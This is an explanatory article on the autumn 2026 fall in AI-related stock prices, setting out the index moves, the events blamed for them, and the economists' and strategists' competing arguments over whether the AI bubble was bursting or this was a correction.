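# Is the AI bubble bursting? What economists and investors said after the November 2026 sell-off

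## What happened to AI stocks from October to December 2026

Shares tied to artificial intelligence (AI) began falling in early October 2026 and fell sharply in the November sell-off. Investors in the United States, Asia and Europe sold shares in companies that design AI chips, build and power data centers, or rent out computing power. Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, lost 11.6%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost 18%. By 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered a little over half of its loss, but it slipped again that Friday.

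The fall started an argument about whether a bubble was bursting. In a bubble, asset prices stay well above what future profits can justify, because buyers expect prices to rise further. People suspected one in AI because companies were spending so much ahead of the revenue. Most of the money went on capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), mainly data centers and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, which build most AI data centers. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power. Neocloud shares fell much further than hyperscaler shares in the early weeks.

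### From the October record to the December slide

On Tuesday 6 October the S&P 500 closed at 7,818.93 and the Nasdaq Composite at 27,599.79, both records, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was approaching a market value of $6 trillion. But Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the bank UBS, warned that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed", meaning that fewer companies were producing the gains. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, a less technology-heavy index of 30 large companies, was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

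The decline began in the week to 16 October, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% and the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, the worst week for both since June. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026) linked the drop in chip shares to doubts about how long the AI construction boom would last. Alphabet and Intel fell later in the month after reporting earnings.

Democrats then won the midterm elections of 3 November decisively, and investors at first seemed to like the result. On 4 November the S&P 500 rose 1.6% and the Dow 3%, the Dow's best day after a midterm in 44 years. But Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that some AI shares were already falling. The power company Vistra fell 14%, the data center supplier Vertiv 13% and Nvidia 3%, while some of the biggest technology companies rose. Overnight the main South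 Korean index dropped more than 5%.

On 5 November the selling reached nearly everything. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353.73 and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5% to 24,315. Chipmakers and neoclouds fell the most. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) listed falls of 17% for Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), 15% for Nebius, 10% for CoreWeave and 9% for Nvidia, compared with 2.2% each for Amazon and Alphabet. The Nasdaq Composite was now almost 12% below its record, which put it in a correction (a fall of at least 10% from a recent high).

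Prices recovered the following week. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up* reported that the Nasdaq fell on Friday 13 November, when Nvidia struggled, but gained over the week. The S&P 500 finished that week only 3.3% below its record.

Most of the losses came over the next five trading days, and the S&P 500 fell on each of them. On Thursday 19 November it lost 2%, and more than 90% of its member companies fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday it lost another 3.7% and closed at 6,910.39, its low of the sell-off. Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining the company's accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite ended the week down 10% and below where it had started the year.

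Xinhua and NPR agree on the size of the fall but differ on how rare such a week was. Xinhua called it the worst week for all three major indexes since early April 2025, while NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) called it the worst for the Nasdaq since March 2020.

By Friday's close the S&P 500 and the Dow were in corrections too. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks about a hundred of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was 20% below its recent high, the threshold for a bear market, according to *美股收盘* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社).

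The rebound started on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, but AI shares fell again on Tuesday and Wednesday. The S&P 500 was down 3.2% at one point on Wednesday but closed only 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). It rose strongly on Friday to close at 7,298.34 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026), making the week Wall Street's best in more than a year. Over November as a whole, the S&P 500 lost 3.1% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, lost 11.7%, according to *Tug-of-War* (2026), a note by the market strategist Ed Yardeni.

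AI shares dropped again on Friday 4 December, the latest close. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297.07 and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,186.78. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked the fall to two pieces of news. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had ended November with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Nvidia also looked likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. The drop was narrower than those in November. Late in the session, more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

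| Close | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October (record) | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 16 October | 7,659.44 | 2.0% | 26,140.03 | 5.3% |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | 5.9% | 24,315.00 | 11.9% |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3.3% | 25,136.27 | 8.9% |
| 20 November (low) | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
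| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 5.3% | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

The levels for 13 November and 1 December are calculated from later closes by reversing the change since each date. For example, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 2.94 points to 7,401.26 on 2 December, so it closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December.

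Percentages in a fall and a rebound don't cancel in the way one might expect. Yardeni observed that the S&P 500 fell 11.6% from its record to its low and then rose 7.1% by 1 December. It's tempting to subtract and conclude that the index was 4.5% short of the record. But the 7.1% applies to the smaller number:

- The fall took the index from 7,818.93 to 6,910.39, a loss of 908.54 points.
- A rise of 7.1% from 6,910.39 adds about 494 points and gives 7,404.20.
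- 7,404.20 divided by 7,818.93 is 0.947, so the index was still 5.3% below its record.

The S&P 500 had to rise 13.1% from its low to return to its record. After the fall on 4 December, it was 5.6% above the low and 6.7% below the record.

### Why reports of the 5 November loss differ

Some accounts put the loss on 5 November at $2.5 trillion and others at $3 trillion. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of stocks.

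The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% that day, losing $2.5 trillion in market value, The Straits Times reported. Reuters' *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as Democrats win prompts AI fears* (2026) put the same sum next to the 5.5% fall in the Nasdaq Composite. A reader could easily think both figures describe one index, because people use "Nasdaq" for the Nasdaq 100, the Composite and the exchange itself.

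The $3 trillion figure comes from Gioino, who counted all US stocks and published at 3:41 p.m., before trading ended. Prices fell further before the close, so the full-day loss was probably somewhat more than $3 trillion. A rough check suggests that the $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion figures are consistent. A 6.4% fall worth $2.5 trillion implies that the Nasdaq 100 was worth about $39 trillion the day before, and a fall of about 4% worth $3 trillion implies that all US stocks were worth about $75 trillion. The larger loss includes most of the smaller one, so adding them would count the same shares twice.

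Both figures are single-day losses. The Nasdaq Composite's 10% fall came two weeks later, over the week of 16–20 November. Nvidia alone lost a similar amount, about $2.6 trillion in market value, but over the seven weeks to 20 November, according to 财联社.

### The events that investors and reporters blamed

In September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. NPR explained that higher rates make it more expensive for AI companies to borrow the billions of dollars they still need to build data centers. Higher rates also affect share prices more directly, by making future profits worth less today. An investor who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay about $68 today for $100 of profit ten years from now; at 5%, the same profit is worth about $61. Companies whose profits lie mostly in the future therefore lose the most value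 when rates rise. On 4 December, traders saw a roughly 95% chance of another quarter-point rise at the Fed's 8–9 December meeting.

**The midterm elections.** Democrats took both chambers of Congress and promised tougher regulation of AI. They also won governorships in states important for data centers, including Texas, where Gina Hinojosa won. Voters considered 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction and, Gioino reported, passed most of them. Investors feared that builders would struggle to get permits. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data center capacity that the US was expected to add in 2028. Nvidia and AMD fell along with the builders because fewer new data centers would mean lower demand for chips. Neoclouds were more exposed than hyperscalers, since a slowdown in Texas would hurt an operator like CoreWeave before it reached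 the large customers that rent from it.

**Jensen Huang's resignation and return.** Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in the second week of November. NPR linked his resignation to a suspected affair with a woman believed to have spied for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in December. His departure unsettled investors well beyond Nvidia's own shareholders. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports that Christopher Wood, head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, said investors were worried that Nvidia would stop backing the cloud start-ups that buy its chips. Share prices jumped at the opening of trade when Nvidia brought Huang back on 23 November.

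The US government restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but some of Nvidia's ended up there anyway. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said that they remained unconvinced by Huang's explanations, and senators questioned him about the chips the next day. "The market is struggling to price the importance of congressional anger," the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Xinhua. The most obvious risk to Nvidia's profits from that anger is tighter export controls, which would reduce its sales or make them slower and more expensive to complete.

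**Anthropic's stock market debut.** Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in an offering of record size. Investors had hoped it would revive enthusiasm for AI shares. The stock rose 17% on its first day, while the S&P 500 fell 2%. On the second day, Anthropic's stock fell 8.5% to about $89, which was still about 7% above the offer price. Morningstar said the stock was under pressure from news that Apple was developing a competing AI agent and from doubts about whether Anthropic's revenue would grow fast enough to cover its spending commitments.

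It's hard to pin the sell-off on any one of these triggers. The Fed moved three weeks before the S&P 500 set its record. The index rose on the first day after the election and fell on the second, and it also fell on the day of Anthropic's successful debut. NPR presented the November falls as the culmination of weeks of worry about whether the AI boom could be sustained, which fits the dates better than any single cause. Explanations like these are also easy to produce after the market closes. Whether the triggers will matter for long is also disputed.

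### Why "has it burst?" has no agreed test

Closing prices are enough to identify a correction or a bear market. Identifying a burst bubble also requires an estimate of future profits, so people who agree on the prices can disagree about whether there is a bubble. If a share falls from $100 to $80, an investor who thinks the company's future profits justify a price of $50 will see a bubble that has further to deflate, while one who thinks they justify $110 will see a bargain.

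A correction alone is fairly weak evidence that a bubble is bursting. Christopher Larkin, head of trading at the broker E*Trade, counted 15 corrections since 1983, five of which became bear markets, according to 财联社. A bear market can also happen without a bubble, for instance because interest rates rise.

One proposed test is to name a group of AI companies in advance and call the bubble burst if their shares fall by a set percentage and stay down for a set time. The test can be checked, but the result depends on the companies, percentage and time chosen. With a threshold of 20%, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite had not fallen far enough on 20 November, and the Nasdaq 100 only just had. Nvidia was down more than 40% from its peak, and CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value by 5 November. If prices must stay down for six months after the November low, the test cannot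 give a result before May 2027.

Another test is whether companies are cutting spending on data center construction. This is closer to what most people worry about, because construction employs people and uses up borrowed money. Changes in spending take longer to show up than changes in share prices, and on 20 November professionals disagreed about whether construction was slowing. Wood said that investors were selling on fears of a peak in AI spending despite "a lack of any compelling evidence" of one. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Treasury Partners, told Cailian Press (财联社) that the market was repricing AI because data center construction was already slowing. So the Nasdaq 100 could be in a bear market, which would meet a price test, while it remained unclear whether spending had started to fall.

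Under a third proposal, the bubble has burst when enough newspapers or experts say it has, for example when five leading financial and general newspapers all declare it, or when 90% of financial experts in a credible survey agree. This avoids choosing a percentage fall, but the newspapers and experts see the same share prices as everyone else and would probably agree only long after the event. On 21 November, the day after the low, NPR reported only fears that "a potential bubble in the sector could be bursting".

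## The case that a bubble is bursting

Three economists argued this case during the sell-off, with different degrees of confidence. Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, moved from doubt to a fairly firm yes. Dean Baker, co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, had no doubts to begin with. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, settled on "probably". Their arguments differ in detail but share four steps:

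1. AI companies are spending enormous sums on data centers and chips.
2. Those companies are unlikely to keep enough of the gains from AI to repay what they spend.
3. Share prices assumed that they would.
4. Investors have begun to notice.

The argument starts with the gap between AI spending and revenue, which is mostly a matter of record. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimated that six companies had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it.

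The argument depends mostly on its second step, which doesn't require AI to fail. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), Krugman grants for the sake of argument that AI will speed up economic growth and shift income from wages to profits. But he says today's leaders may not get those profits, because cheap competitors, many of them Chinese, are already challenging them. The profits also have to come quickly, since technology companies expect an AI chip to earn money for only five or six years. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026), Ryan Cummings expects AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but too late to justify the present spending.

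On the third step, Krugman wrote that the market was valuing every hyperscaler as a future Microsoft, with decades of huge profits ahead, but that some might instead resemble WorldCom, a telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002. He added that US shares were worth more relative to GDP than at the dot-com peak, a measure known as the Buffett indicator.

He illustrated the fourth step with Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. In his account, AI shares were too expensive long before October, and investors noticed in November. The sell-off is direct evidence only for this step. It shows that many investors changed their minds about AI companies, but they could have been wrong to do so.

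### Krugman's view from 8 to 23 November

On 8 November, three days after the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, Krugman argued in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that if AI were a bubble and it burst, the result would almost certainly be a recession. He noted that hyperscaler shares were 27% below their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive, but he didn't know whether this was a real turning point.

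Four days later, Krugman recorded a conversation with Bernstein and Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. In the transcript, *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Krugman calls himself "surprisingly uncertain". He leaned towards thinking AI was a bubble because the companies that spent the most on the internet during the dot-com boom captured little of the gain. But the technology analyst Azeem Azhar, who he thinks understands AI far better than he does, had given him reasons why the spending made sense.

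Krugman also saw no popular mania for AI shares in 2026 like those he remembered from earlier bubbles. In the late 1990s, bars showed the financial channel CNBC instead of sports, and the housing bubble had television programs such as *Flip This House*. In 2026, established companies were doing most of the spending on AI.

The lack of a mania among small investors is a difficulty for this case because of how bubbles usually grow. Krugman described the process in February 2025 in *have we been partying like its 1999*, drawing on the economist Robert Shiller. Early buyers profit because later buyers push the price up. Their profits attract more buyers, and the price collapses when the new buyers run out. If small investors aren't the ones buying, someone else must be. In *The Chips Are Down*, a video talk from mid-2026, Krugman said corporate managers feared missing out and felt obliged to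 adopt AI whether or not it paid. In the November conversation he also suggested, half joking, that the boom was "a tech-bro midlife crisis", in which long-established billionaires were trying to repeat their early triumphs. Either could explain why companies overspend on AI, but neither quite explains why shareholders would overpay for the companies.

By 23 November the S&P 500 had fallen on five consecutive trading days, and Krugman had moved from a conditional judgment to a "bubble verdict". He was less confident than in 2005, when he diagnosed the US housing bubble in The New York Times, because AI is radically new and historical patterns might not apply to it, though he thought they probably would. The comparison is sensible because houses serve much the same purpose from one decade to the next, so their prices are easier to judge than the price of a company selling something new.

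However, little in Krugman's argument of 23 November was new. He chose the Buffett indicator because it needs no forecast of AI revenue, and he doesn't believe he understands the technology or the markets well enough to make one. But his figures for it stopped at 30 September, so they can't explain why he changed his mind between 12 and 23 November. He also credited Baker with explaining especially clearly why AI companies might not keep the profits, but he had raised that doubt himself on 8 November. Most likely, he had long leaned towards believing there was a bubble, and the week of 16–20 November convinced him.

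### Baker on why neoclouds fell first

Baker published a tally of share prices after each of the two worst weeks. In the first week, the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren fell by 15.4%, 16% and 9.7% respectively, according to *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026). CoreWeave had lost more than half its value over twelve months and Iren more than two-thirds. Most hyperscalers barely moved or rose in the first week. This is consistent with Krugman's figure of 27%, because he measured from the peak rather than over a single week.

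Two weeks later the hyperscalers fell too (Baker, 2026, *The AI Bubble*). The table compares Baker's figures for each week, except the second Nvidia figure, which comes from Croucher (2026), *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

| Company | Week to 6 November | Week to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +7.9% | −7.4% |
| Alphabet | +2.1% | −10.3% |
| Microsoft | +1.7% | −7.5% |
| Meta | −0.8% | −12.6% |
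| Nvidia | −8.8% | −23% |

After the first week, Baker suggested that the election had caused the sudden fall, while warning that this explanation might assume financial markets are more rational than they are. Doubts about AI profits had circulated for months, so Baker reasoned that they couldn't explain the timing. In that week's election, voters of both parties had turned against data centers. Neoclouds, which do little except build and rent out data centers, now faced fewer permits, stricter environmental conditions and larger payments to local communities, all of which would cut their profits even if demand for computing held up.

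Baker thought the same news might be good for the hyperscalers. Their main businesses are hugely profitable, but their investment had outgrown their cash flow and they were borrowing heavily. If the data centers were never going to pay off, a voter revolt that stopped companies from building them would save shareholders money. He pointed to Microsoft, which had just canceled an agreement to rent computing power from Oracle, as a sign that companies had begun to pull back.

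Baker made an exception for Oracle, the smallest of the hyperscalers, whose shares fell 11.2% that week. Oracle has no comparable business to fall back on, and he thought it was already too deeply committed to turn back. Oracle's longest-dated bonds yielded more than 8.7%, a level typical of companies that lenders consider risky.

Baker wrote that Alphabet's 10.3% fall in the second week undermined his story that the hyperscalers might escape without much harm. He didn't offer another explanation. Bernstein and Cummings had described one possible reason in October. Some hyperscalers own stakes in the AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, and also sell them computing power. If cheaper rivals undercut the labs, those hyperscalers lose on both their stakes and their sales. Another possible explanation is that investors were selling almost everything, as more than 90% of the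 companies in the S&P 500 fell on 19 November. It isn't possible to tell from weekly prices which explanation is right.

Baker believes there is a bubble regardless of who fell first. His main argument, in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), is that AI is cheap. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need more than $1 trillion a year in revenue to be profitable and can't earn it when low-cost models are good enough for nearly every task. He goes too far in writing that "almost no one has any use" for the labs' best models. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in November, though this is only about 5% of $1 trillion.

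Baker was pleased that share prices were falling. He compared a bubble to a socialist planning office that insists on pouring money into antiquated factories, because both send money to the wrong places. The longer a bubble grows, he argued, the more the economy wastes and the more savers stand to lose. He acknowledged that the fall would hurt people who had done nothing to cause it, such as workers with retirement savings in index funds, members of pension funds, and perhaps customers of insurers that had invested in AI companies. He wrote that it would have been better for the bubble to burst a year earlier, but that bursting now was much better than lasting another year.

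This argument is persuasive if AI is a bubble, but it gives no reason to think that AI is one. If the data centers would have paid for themselves, stopping early would also waste money.

Baker stated as fact that Nvidia had sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, including its most advanced ones, to Chinese front companies, but this is an allegation. Much of the suspicion concerns Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. Nvidia has said that claims that Megaspeed diverted chips to China were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), and Megaspeed also denies them. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but insisted that Nvidia had complied with US export law and had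 never knowingly diverted chips, as Gulf News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reports. Baker expected Nvidia to lose this revenue. If the sums are as large as he believes, stricter enforcement would cost Nvidia those sales whether or not it knew where the chips were going.

Baker also thought that Huang's successor might stop arranging the financing deals that had supported other AI companies, and mentioned the regulator's interest in those deals. The board reinstated Huang the same day, but the regulator remained interested in the deals.

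### Bernstein's "probably"

"When I'm being disciplined, I describe it as probably a bubble," Bernstein said in the conversation with Krugman. He also expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally. He thought it fair to ask people with his view whether they had sold their own shares in the sector, and said he had sold some of his, including all his shares in SpaceX, one of the six big spenders that he and Cummings track.

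The two first made their case on 14 October 2025 in a New York Times opinion piece, *The A.I. Bubble Looks Real*. They argued that investors expected very high profits from AI, and that "this probably-a-bubble will pop" if weak performance or slow adoption made them doubt those profits would come. Over the following year Bernstein grew more worried, for two reasons.

The gap between spending and revenue widened. Bernstein and Cummings calculated in September 2026 that the revenue needed to close it had become implausibly large, and the companies planned to spend far more by 2030. Slow adoption is normal for a new technology. Electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took about another 30 years to reach 80%. But a company whose chips lose their value in six years can't wait decades for the benefits.

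The other reason is debt. In October 2025, companies such as Meta and Amazon were paying for much of the construction out of their own cash flow. By November 2026, as Bernstein told Krugman, they were borrowing much more. The borrowing makes a fall more dangerous, though it doesn't make a bubble more likely. A company that spends borrowed money badly may fail to repay its lenders, as well as losing money for its shareholders.

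### How much does a price fall confirm?

Skeptics had been calling AI a bubble for well over a year by November 2026, and anyone who predicts a fall for long enough will eventually see one. Furman illustrated this with his own mistake in the same conversation. In April 2017 he decided that Tesla was a bubble because the market valued it above Ford and General Motors, although it made a tiny fraction of the cars they did. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%, and Furman said, "There's no collapse that's going to make me correct." The shares would have to fall by more than 95% to return to the price he thought was absurd.

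AI skeptics do better by this standard than Furman did on Tesla, but not by as much as the November headlines suggest. Bernstein and Cummings acknowledged that by late September 2026 the stock market had risen 15% since their opinion piece, and shares in AI companies had risen more than 25%. The S&P 500 set its record of 7,818.93 after that, so if they were measuring the market by that index, it stood no higher than about 6,800 when they first wrote. Its closing low on 20 November was 6,910.39, still slightly above that level.

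Share prices at individual companies give more mixed evidence. On 16 November, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped. He had used the phrase "peak bubble" in September 2025 about the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI, and Oracle's shares had since fallen about 61%. But shares in the chipmaker Micron had nearly tripled in the year to 6 November, even after losing 22% in a week, according to Baker's first tally. Someone who sold every AI share in the autumn of 2025 would have avoided Oracle's losses but missed Micron's gains.

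Krugman's record shows how hard it is to interpret a market fall while it is happening. In February 2025 he saw strong similarities between AI and the dot-com bubble, but suggested that this one might end "not with a pop, but with a giant tech-bro bailout". That October, in *Technology Bubbles* (2025), he compared the boom to Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, and the next month, in *Warning*, he wrote that his "personal guess" was that AI was in a bubble. When chip shares plunged in mid-2026, he suggested in *The Chips Are Down* that this might be what "a quasi-bubble quasi-bursting" looked like, but warned against reading too much into it. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had dropped almost 8% in a day but was still up 157% over the year, and he listed two recent market declines that had proved to be false alarms. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite then set records on 6 October.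 That day, in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), he called attempts to answer the bubble question "at best educated guesses".

A rough calculation shows how much a correction should change someone's opinion about whether AI is a bubble. There have been 15 corrections since 1983, so the chance of one in any given year is about 35%. Suppose an investor began October thinking there was a 50% chance that AI was a bubble.

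- If a bubble made a correction certain within the year, seeing one should raise the investor's estimate from 50% to 74%, which is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35).
- If a bubble made a correction only 60% likely, the estimate should rise to 63%.

The heaviest losses fell on the companies most dependent on AI spending, which supports the skeptics' argument that this was no ordinary correction. But the losses would likely have followed the same pattern if investors were reacting to the election or to higher interest rates, because both threatened those companies.

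Skeptics can also be early and still be right. Krugman was right about housing in a column published in August 2005, about a year before US house prices peaked. His column on the dot-com bubble appeared on 12 March 2000, almost exactly at the Nasdaq's peak, timing he attributed to "sheer luck". Baker (2026) wrote in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* on 2 November that the timing of a burst is "impossible to predict". He may be right, but a forecast without a date is very hard to prove wrong. Skeptics can count a fall as confirmation and treat a recovery as a pause in the decline, as several recoveries turned out to be after the dot-com peak.

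Baker's estimate of how far shares could fall also suggests that November's drop was a small part of a burst. He calculated that US shares would lose about $40 trillion, or half their value, if they returned to their historical average price relative to earnings. The S&P 500's fall of 11.6% was less than a quarter of that. A week later, Baker named an indicator that doesn't rely on investors' moods: the official index of producer prices for computers and components, which had been rising at a double-digit rate for a year and a half. He argued that if those increases slow, demand for AI hardware is weakening.

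## The case that this was a correction in a rising market

Analysts often treat a share price as the product of two numbers, the earnings per share they forecast for the next twelve months and the forward P/E, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. If analysts forecast earnings of $5 a share and investors pay 20 times that, the share costs $100. If investors become willing to pay only 16 times, the price falls to $80 even though the forecast has not changed.

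Optimists saw the sell-off in the autumn of 2026 as a correction and a good time to buy. Prices had fallen while forecast earnings kept rising. Yardeni (2026) reported in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD* that analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn 30.4% more per share in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, after growth of 27.7% in the third. Optimists saw no recession coming that would cut those earnings, and they believed that the events that had frightened investors would pass.

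Ed Yardeni made this case in the most detail, in notes that his firm, Yardeni Research, publishes several times a week. The technology analyst Dan Ives and the columnist Wolfgang Münchau made it more briefly. Yardeni, who sells research to investors, and Ives, who made his name at the brokerage Wedbush Securities, both gain when clients want to own shares, which is a reason to check their claims.

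Skeptics reply that the earnings forecasts assume AI spending will continue, which is the point in dispute. Much of chipmakers' earnings comes from other companies' spending on AI, and Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*, described the pessimists' worry that this spending "flips like a light switch". Yardeni concedes that analysts usually recognize recessions only after investors have marked prices down.

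### Yardeni's notes from September to December

Three weeks before the S&P 500 set its record, Yardeni told clients to be careful. On 15 September he cut his year-end target for the index from 8,400 to 7,900 and advised caution until after the midterm elections, when he expected chances to buy. He gave the arithmetic in *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?* (Yardeni, 2026). He still forecast S&P 500 earnings of $425 per share for 2027, but now thought that investors would pay 18.6 times that amount instead of 19.8 times. Multiplying gives roughly the two targets:

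- $425 × 19.8 = 8,415
- $425 × 18.6 = 7,905

So he was worried about investors' mood rather than profits. He expected wars, rising bond yields, US politics and doubts about AI to spoil that mood.

The first bad week for AI shares, in mid-October, convinced many skeptics that the bubble was bursting. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKET CALL*, replied on 17 October that AI was "too big to fail". Lenders had begun to charge riskier AI borrowers such as CoreWeave and Oracle much more, and he welcomed this as lenders doing their job. He thought more expensive credit "should deflate the AI bubble without bursting it". If some borrowers defaulted anyway, he expected the industry's leaders and their protectors in government to deal with the consequences, because they had too much at stake.

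He may be right about a rescue, but it wouldn't necessarily help shareholders. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, the company went on making cars, but its shareholders lost almost everything.

After the plunge of 5 November, Yardeni called the backlash against AI a "speed bump, not a roadblock" and kept his target of 7,900. In *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) on 7 November, he noted that the Nasdaq had recovered quickly from two similar falls, after the tariff announcements of spring 2025 and after the Iran war began in 2026, and that the equal-weight S&P 500 was still near its record. This index gives every company the same weight, so Nvidia affects it no more than a supermarket chain does. Its strength is good evidence that investors weren't expecting the whole economy to collapse. It helps little in judging whether AI was a bubble, because AI shares would also fall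 much further than the rest if an AI bubble were bursting.

The next day Yardeni repeated the speed-bump argument in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, under the headline "Air Coming Out Of AI Bubble" (Yardeni, 2026). The two are consistent if a bubble can deflate slowly, as he had suggested in October. He and Krugman therefore disagree mainly about what happens next, more than about whether some AI shares had been too expensive. Yardeni expects the excess to shrink gradually while rising earnings support the market, whereas Krugman expects a collapse and a recession.

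On 14 November, with the S&P 500 at 7,561.67, Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, thought the index was ready to rally to 7,900 by the end of the year. It fell 8.6% over the following week. On 21 November, in another *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026), he admitted, "We got more of a buying opportunity than we bargained for." The headline referred to both a bull-market correction and a "tech-wreck" bear market. He thought it was a correction and cut his target to 7,500, which was still 8.5% above Friday's close and a larger rise than he had predicted a week earlier.

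Yardeni ruled out a bear market because he saw no recession coming. But bear markets can happen without recessions. US shares had one in 2022, while the Fed was raising interest rates, and no recession followed. Yardeni used that example himself on 28 November in *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026), when he allowed that the correction might become a bear market but expected any bear market to be short and shallow, as in 2022.

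He changed his historical examples that week too. On 25 November, in *A Thanksgiving Serving Of Economic Optimism* (Yardeni, 2026), he wrote that investors had feared recessions in 2018 and 2020 that never came. The United States did have a short, very deep recession in 2020. Three days later he cited 2018 and 2022 instead, and those examples are sound. He then wrote that investors are from Mars and analysts from Venus, and that he was betting on the Martians. His headline reversed the planets, and he was clearly backing the analysts.

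By 1 December Yardeni was calling the November fall an "AI Panic Attack" that the fundamentals didn't justify, and asking whether it was over. AI shares fell again three days later. On 5 December he wrote in *US MARKET CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) that AI jitters persisted. He kept his year-end target of 7,500 and his forecast that the index would reach 10,000 by the end of 2029.

| Date | Latest S&P 500 close | Year-end target | Yardeni's judgment | Change in the index by 4 December |
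|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 7,585.73 | 7,900 (previously 8,400) | Be cautious until after the midterms | −3.8% |
| 17 October | 7,659.44 | 7,900 | Dearer credit will deflate the bubble slowly | −4.7% |
| 5 November | 7,353.73 | 7,900 | This is the buying opportunity | −0.8% |
| 14 November | 7,561.67 | 7,900 | A rally is coming | −3.5% |
| 21 November | 6,910.39 | 7,500 | A correction, not a bear market | +5.6% |
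| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 7,500 | The panic went too far | −1.4% |

### Did Yardeni call the low?

On 1 December Yardeni wrote that he had called the 20 November low in his note of Saturday 21 November. On 28 November, however, he had dated that conclusion to the evening of Monday 23 November and worded it more weakly, saying that the S&P 500 "may have bottomed".

The two days matter because the market jumped in between. Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang on Monday morning, and the S&P 500 was up 4.1% during the day's trading, according to AP's *US stocks soar and recover much of last week's brutal loss* (2026). The earlier account is more believable because Yardeni quoted his own words in it. His new target on 21 November implied that prices would be higher by the end of the year, but an index can fall much further first, so a year-end target isn't a prediction that the market has already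 hit its low.

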